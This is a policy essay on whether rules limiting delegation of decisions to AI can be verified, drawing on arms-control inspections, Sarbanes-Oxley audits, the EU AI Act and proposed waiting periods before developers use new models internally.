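The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat. If λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10, the temptation is 4. If A's satellites and spies detect a failed attempt 20% of the time, B expects to lose 2.8, so it cheats and no deal is possible. If inspectors raised the chance of detection, τ, to 50%, B would expect to lose 5.5 and would comply. But inspectors might also learn where B's bases are weakest. If that made an attack attractive to A, B would keep them out, and there would again be no deal.

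Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three cases that together account for almost 40% of all military build-up in the past two centuries. One is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him, not because he had weapons to hide. An organisation's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is breaking a rule. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

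Their model assumes that A may fail to notice cheating but never accuses B when B has complied. That assumption suits weapons better than delegation. In the claims office example, false accusations would be common, because an investigator who relied on logs could not tell the reading office from the signing office. If she penalised both, the reading office would lose its reward whatever it did, and would have no reason to keep reading.

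Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines which technologies make this conflict worse. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so the paper compares 24 technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspection would expose. The comparison found four patterns.

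| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: states agreed limits and had many ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits but relied on spying or restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspections because guns and armour made a warship easy to recognise in the shipyard. Enrichment plants look alike whatever the uranium is for, so inspectors had to go inside. States accepted these inspections because such a plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military purpose is hard to identify and whose inspection would reveal too much about other military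 systems. They expect military AI to fall into it, because any sign of a system's purpose would be buried in its source code and AI will be part of so many other systems that states would not let rivals inspect it.

The three sample rules don't all belong in the dead zone, though. The launch rule does, because a command network touches nearly everything a military wants to hide. The research ceiling probably does when the verifier is a rival state. The benefits rule has the same detection problem, but a national regulator has no plans to attack a benefits office and may already have the right to read its files. That makes the rule more like the case of nuclear fuel plants, where outsiders have to go inside to tell civilian from military uses but can do so without exposing too many secrets.

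A War on the Rocks article applies both theories to monitoring of AI compute. It adds that better analysis, including analysis by AI, helps a verifier detect cheating but also infer other secrets from the same data, even years after it was collected. An inspected state therefore has to guess what its rival's future tools could extract from today's records. The article argues that a regime should let the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. The neutron readings came close to this, since the Soviet escorts held a copy of every measurement.

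The article also describes how negotiators settled for partial checks. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

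Verification may not be the main obstacle, however. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be willing to make a deal. New START supports this view, since it lapsed even though its designers had solved the technical problem of counting warheads.

### Sealed records of human control

Because inspections of AI systems look unpromising, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities, by watching the effects of actions. They concede that a state could respond only after the damage was done. Ten years earlier, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann worked out a scheme of this kind for weapons in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013).

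Gubrud and Altmann considered a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. A drone that a pilot steers remotely can look identical to one that picks its own targets, and a software update might turn one into the other. They therefore proposed that states collect evidence of human control each time they use a remotely operated weapon. The system would record what the operator saw and ordered. The state would keep the recording and make a hash, or digital fingerprint, of it. If another state later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, investigators could ask for the recording and use the hash to check that it hadn't been altered.

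The proposal deals directly with who decides, which almost nothing else in arms control does. It also keeps most of the secrets, because a state would open a recording only when somebody challenged a particular attack. But it has several weaknesses:

- A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the recording since the state sealed it. It doesn't show that the recording was true. A state could film an officer pressing a button that was connected to nothing.
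- A state that used an autonomous weapon might make no recording. Investigators would have to learn of the attack and establish who carried it out before they could ask for one.
- An operator who approved a target every few seconds would produce a complete set of valid recordings. As with Cigna's doctors, the timing might give her away, but a slower operator who never disagreed with the machine would look fine.
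- The recording would reveal how well the weapon's sensors work, so a state might refuse to open it even when it had complied.

The scheme would transfer more easily to benefits or insurance than to war. Every refused claim produces a letter, and the recipient has a reason to complain, so an investigator would know which records to demand. The scheme would be nearly useless for the launch rule, because a launch order would be recorded only when someone gave it, and after a launch there might be no one left to investigate.

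### Turning posture into something visible

Inspectors have sometimes been able to check posture, usually after negotiators tied a promise about readiness to an object or an event. New START required each side to keep its reserve missiles at specified sites away from the launchers, and barred both from building systems for reloading launchers quickly. Each government cared about how fast the other could fire a second salvo, which is a matter of posture, but inspectors only had to check where the missiles were.

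Storing warheads apart from missiles works in the same way. China kept most of its warheads in storage for decades, although Western estimates suggest that it has recently mounted some on missiles. Most analysts think India and Pakistan have stored theirs in much the same way. Inspectors can't check China's no-first-use pledge, but they could pick a missile and check that it carried no warheads, much as American and Russian inspectors used to count the warheads on each other's missiles. To break a rule requiring separate storage, a state would have to move warheads from guarded bunkers to missile bases, and a rival's satellites might notice the convoys. The rule can't prevent a first strike, but it can slow preparations for one and give the other side some warning.

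Negotiators treated military exercises similarly. European governments feared that an army might gather for a supposed exercise and then attack. In the Stockholm agreement of 1986, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, promised 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops and allowed short-notice inspections on their territory. A state that gathered 13,000 troops without notice broke the agreement whether or not it planned to invade, so inspectors did not have to determine its intentions.

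### Whether delegation has an equivalent

For the launch rule, the counterpart of a warhead in storage would be launch-order equipment with no connection to any computer running an AI model. Two states could agree to this separation and require a person to turn a physical key. An inspector could trace the cables, which would help rule out the worst case, a machine that fires by itself, at least for the equipment she was allowed to see.

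Keeping warheads in storage is useful to a verifier because bringing them back takes time and requires trucks, which the verifier could detect. Disconnecting an AI model from a launch system is easier to undo, since somebody could reconnect a cable in minutes or carry the model's output across the gap on a sheet of paper. An inspection that found no connection also wouldn't show whether an officer would turn the key because of a model's warning of incoming missiles.

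In the claims office, the staff are the nearest thing to a countable object. Careful reading takes more than 300 people, and an inspector could count them. The regulator could also borrow from the rules on military exercises and require the insurer to switch off its model for one announced day, then count the letters sent to see how many claims were settled. Four people spending 15 minutes on each file could settle about 130 claims in an eight-hour shift, while an office of 300 could get through nearly all of the day's claims.

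That test would detect an office without enough people, but not one where 300 competent people sign whatever the model proposes on every day except the day of the test. Capable staff can stop paying attention from one file to the next, whereas a missile without a warhead can't destroy anything until somebody fits one.

The comparison with arms control fails in other ways too. New START inspectors could freeze the movement of missiles at a base when they arrived, so they counted the missiles that had been there the day before. Staff at a claims office that normally leaves decisions to a model can start reading the files on the morning of the visit. Missiles are also scarce and carry identifiers, while an insurer can copy a model for free. Claims have numbers, but a claim number doesn't record who decided the claim. Finally, 18 visits a year were a meaningful sample of one country's missile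 bases, but they would cover only a small fraction of an industry with thousands of insurers.

Writers on AI agreements have mostly borrowed the parts of arms control that deal with objects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres, with precedents such as the satellite photographs that nuclear inspectors use and American checks on exported weapons. Of the ten, only whistleblowers and inspections of AI developers, including staff interviews, seem likely to reveal anything about whether people or AI systems make the decisions.

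Delegating work to AI can also be faster and harder to reverse than mounting warheads. When warheads are stored apart from their missiles, mounting them takes time, and a state that has mounted them can easily take them off again. An insurer can hand its claims to a model in an afternoon. If it then dismisses the 300 people who used to read the files, it might need a year to hire and train replacements. A regulator who discovered the change after a few months could order the insurer to stop, but no one would be left to do the work.

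## Delegation rules that can be checked

A government that can't observe whether a person or an AI makes a decision can write its rule about something it can observe. Arms control negotiators did this when they turned promises about readiness into rules about where a state stores its warheads. Three rules of this kind would limit some delegation to AI, but they would miss other cases and forbid some harmless uses.

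| Rule | How a verifier would check it | Delegation it would miss | Harmless use it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved models in designated functions, such as benefit decisions | Compare signed hardware reports with a list of approved models | An approved model that refuses every claim | A clerk translating a letter with an unlisted program |
| No AI write access to designated systems, such as launch control or payment release | Inspect the permissions and try to act from the AI's account | A person who approves every AI recommendation unread | Software that freezes a stolen bank card |
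| A minimum delay before a developer uses a new model internally | Compare dated model hashes with logs of internal jobs | Research led by an older model | A new model that takes notes in meetings |

### Approved models

The hardware for the first rule largely exists. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips support, could let customers know exactly which model they are dealing with. He thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial work but wouldn't rely on it against a determined great power, so it suits a benefits agency better than a nuclear command post.

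The "designated function" is harder to verify. A hash identifies a model but not the work it is doing, so the agency would have to name the machines that handle benefit decisions. An inspector would then have to make sure that no clerk was pasting claimants' letters into a chatbot on a phone.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that regulators approve each use of a model in a particular field, with a named organisation accountable for it. Their main reason is that a model's abilities vary widely between similar tasks. In one experiment they cite, management consultants using AI did better on many tasks than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Under their proposal, a system must meet all of six requirements for approval, including monitoring, a way to appeal and a plan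 for withdrawing it.

A regulator could check more in the claims office if she approved specific uses of a model. Suppose she approved it only for summarising files. A proposed refusal looks different from a summary, so a verifier who could read a sample of the outputs would catch arrangements B and C. But this rule would also ban the reading office's arrangement, in which staff make up their own minds before they see the model's proposal. An insurer could also stay within the approval by asking for summaries that leave no doubt about the outcome, such as a page that mentions the groundwater exclusion three times.

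### Write access

An account with write access to a system can change its records or make it act, while one with read access can only view it. As with a ban on full automation, an inspector could use a test claim and the access logs to check that the AI has no write access to the insurer's payment system. The rule would have to cover ordinary software that acts on the model's answer, because otherwise the insurer could connect the model to the payment system through a ten-line program. The simplest version of the rule requires a card or key that a person holds. For launch control, the equivalent rule would require a physical gap between the model and the launch equipment.

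Suppose a staff member inserts her card and approves 2,500 proposed refusals at ten seconds each, without opening a file. The model's account has no write access and every refusal is logged under her credentials, so the office has complied with the rule even though the AI decided every claim.

A regulator could tighten the rule by limiting how many refusals each card can approve. If each card worked for only 32 files a shift, the number a person can read carefully, the office would need 313 cards. The insurer would have to pay 313 people whether or not they read the files, so having them sign unread would no longer save money. Some staff might still skip the reading, and simple windscreen claims would take up cards unnecessarily. But inspectors can count cards and check them against the payroll.

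The ban on write access would block some valuable automation. Banks use software to freeze stolen cards within moments, and customers would lose money while they waited for an employee to approve the freeze. The rule could allow AI to hold payments and pay claims, but not to release payments or refuse claims.

### A delay before internal use

In November 2026, Dario Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successor, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The AI Futures Project had suggested nine months.

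*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes the most checkable version. A developer would send an auditor the hash of each checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during or after training). Staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named checkpoint early. If the auditor could also see the hashes of the models running on the company's chips, the developer would have to explain any hash that was missing from the auditor's list or too recent.

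Anthropic's rule is harder to check because it bars the new model only from research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as that research and what counts as exempt safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research by looking at what a model is doing, though it expects this to take some trial and error. A ban on nearly all internal use would spare auditors most of these judgements, but it would also stop the model from taking notes in meetings. Auditors would still have to check the exception for safety testing, because a test of whether a model can write faster training code produces that code if the model succeeds.

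Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In its forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the best model already in use. The forecast is contestable, but the same problem applies to limits on delegation, since a laboratory could obey a nine-month delay and still let a ten-month-old model lead all of its research.

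In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes allowing only publicly released models in internal research. Anyone can check whether a model is public, but outsiders may take a while to learn that a laboratory is using an unreleased one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

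### How auditors test a company's controls

None of the three rules specifies what people do with the model's answer. Financial auditors have spent two decades checking something similar, namely whether the people who are supposed to review a company's transactions actually do so.

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 makes managers of listed companies assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep financial reports accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor must assess the controls too. Suppose a company requires a second employee to approve every supplier's invoice above $10,000. The process goes roughly like this:

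1. Managers write down the control, who carries it out, what error it should stop and what record it leaves.
2. The auditor follows one invoice through the whole process and judges whether the control would work if people followed it.
3. She draws a sample of past invoices, often 25 or more for a control that staff use daily, and looks for evidence of the approval. If staff skip the control one time in ten, 25 invoices have a 93% chance of including a failure (1 − 0.9²⁵).
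4. She carries out the control again herself on some of them. This is called reperformance. She compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, and decides whether she would have approved it.
5. If the failures leave a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts, she reports a "material weakness", and managers may not call the controls effective.
6. The chief executive and the finance chief certify the company's reports. Under another section of the act, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if it was wilful.

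In 2013, the board that oversees American auditors warned them that a signature on a review is little evidence, by itself, that the review worked. The remedy is reperformance, which in the claims office would mean having an auditor decide 1,000 past claims again without seeing the model's proposals. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, she would find about 20 errors. Staff in the reading office, who catch nine errors in ten, would have corrected about 18 of them. Staff in the signing office, who reverse 2% of proposals at random, would most likely have corrected none.

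At fifteen minutes a file, this would take her 250 hours, or about six weeks. Unlike a test with planted errors, it would not change what staff see on their screens, and staff could not prepare for it because they have already decided the claims. But the auditor needs an unaltered record of what the model proposed, she can miss the same persuasive errors as the staff, and she learns little if the model is almost never wrong.

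### The detection record

Auditors have often missed weak controls. Rice (2011) summarises a study of companies that all had control weaknesses, only 32.4% of which disclosed one in their section 404 reports. Most of the companies and their auditors had declared the controls effective. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies that reported their weaknesses only when they amended their reports.

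There is also evidence that the audits are useful. According to Compliance Week's *study asserts link between control weaknesses fraud*, researchers in Texas found that companies whose auditors had criticised their controls were more likely to have a fraud come to light later. The link came from weaknesses that gave people a general opportunity to commit fraud, not from faults in particular accounts. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) found that, among companies claiming effective controls, those where only managers had vouched for the controls later corrected their accounts at a 46% higher rate than those where an auditor had vouched too. Companies without an auditor's report were mostly small, so size may explain part of the gap.

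Companies dislike the expense of the outside audits. In testimony quoted by CFO magazine, the president of the New York Stock Exchange blamed them for much of the decline in the number of American public companies, and said nobody had clearly shown that the audits reduced fraud.

Suppose audits of delegation caught a third of violators and never flagged a compliant insurer. A regulator who thought there was a 20% chance that an insurer was breaking the rule would lower her estimate to about 14% after a clean audit. That change is modest, but 10,000 valid proofs of inference would not change her estimate at all.

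### The EU AI Act

The duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for "high-risk" systems resemble the first steps of a section 404 audit. Article 12 requires developers to build systems that log events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

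These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes systems that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, so the duties overlap with the benefits rule. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims, such as one for a flooded kitchen.

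Section 404 auditors test whether a control worked, while Articles 14 and 26 mostly require an organisation to make oversight possible. The signing office could comply by training its four employees and giving them the authority to overrule the model and a button for doing it. The act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the log must identify both people. For most other high-risk uses, developers assess their own compliance, and no outside auditor has to repeat the assessment each year. The logs could still be very useful to a national authority that wanted to repeat it, provided that they preserved the model's proposals.

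The AI Act may not cover the research ceiling, because its duties on general-purpose models exclude models used only for research before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) considers whether use in the developer's own business could count as putting a model on the market, which would bring some internal models under the act. Other rules, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to report on the risks of internal use. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits of such reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game.

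### What these audits depend on

Section 404 works as well as it does because American law gives auditors three things:

- Access. An auditor whom managers refuse to show the records can't give a clean opinion, and a company without one soon has trouble with its regulator and its stock exchange.
- Named people. A particular executive signs the certificate, lives within reach of the police and has a career to lose.
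- Courts. A judge can order a company to produce its emails, hear from former employees and settle what a disputed word means.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, follows the same outline but is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers as technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord sets no common testing method.

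OpenAI has since let four outside groups assess its models from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. What employees say may be some of the best evidence of whether a company is keeping to a limit on delegation.

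Rival states give each other even less power to check compliance. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's auditors randomly sample launch orders from an exercise. No general could be prosecuted abroad for signing a false certificate, and no court could force either government to hand over its records.

Even getting access to ordinary accounting records can take strong outside pressure. For years, China kept American inspectors from examining the firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove such companies from American exchanges if the inspectors were shut out for three years in a row. In 2022 China let inspectors work in Hong Kong, and they reported full access. China gave way because its companies wanted American investors. The same threat wouldn't work on a nuclear command, which doesn't need investors.
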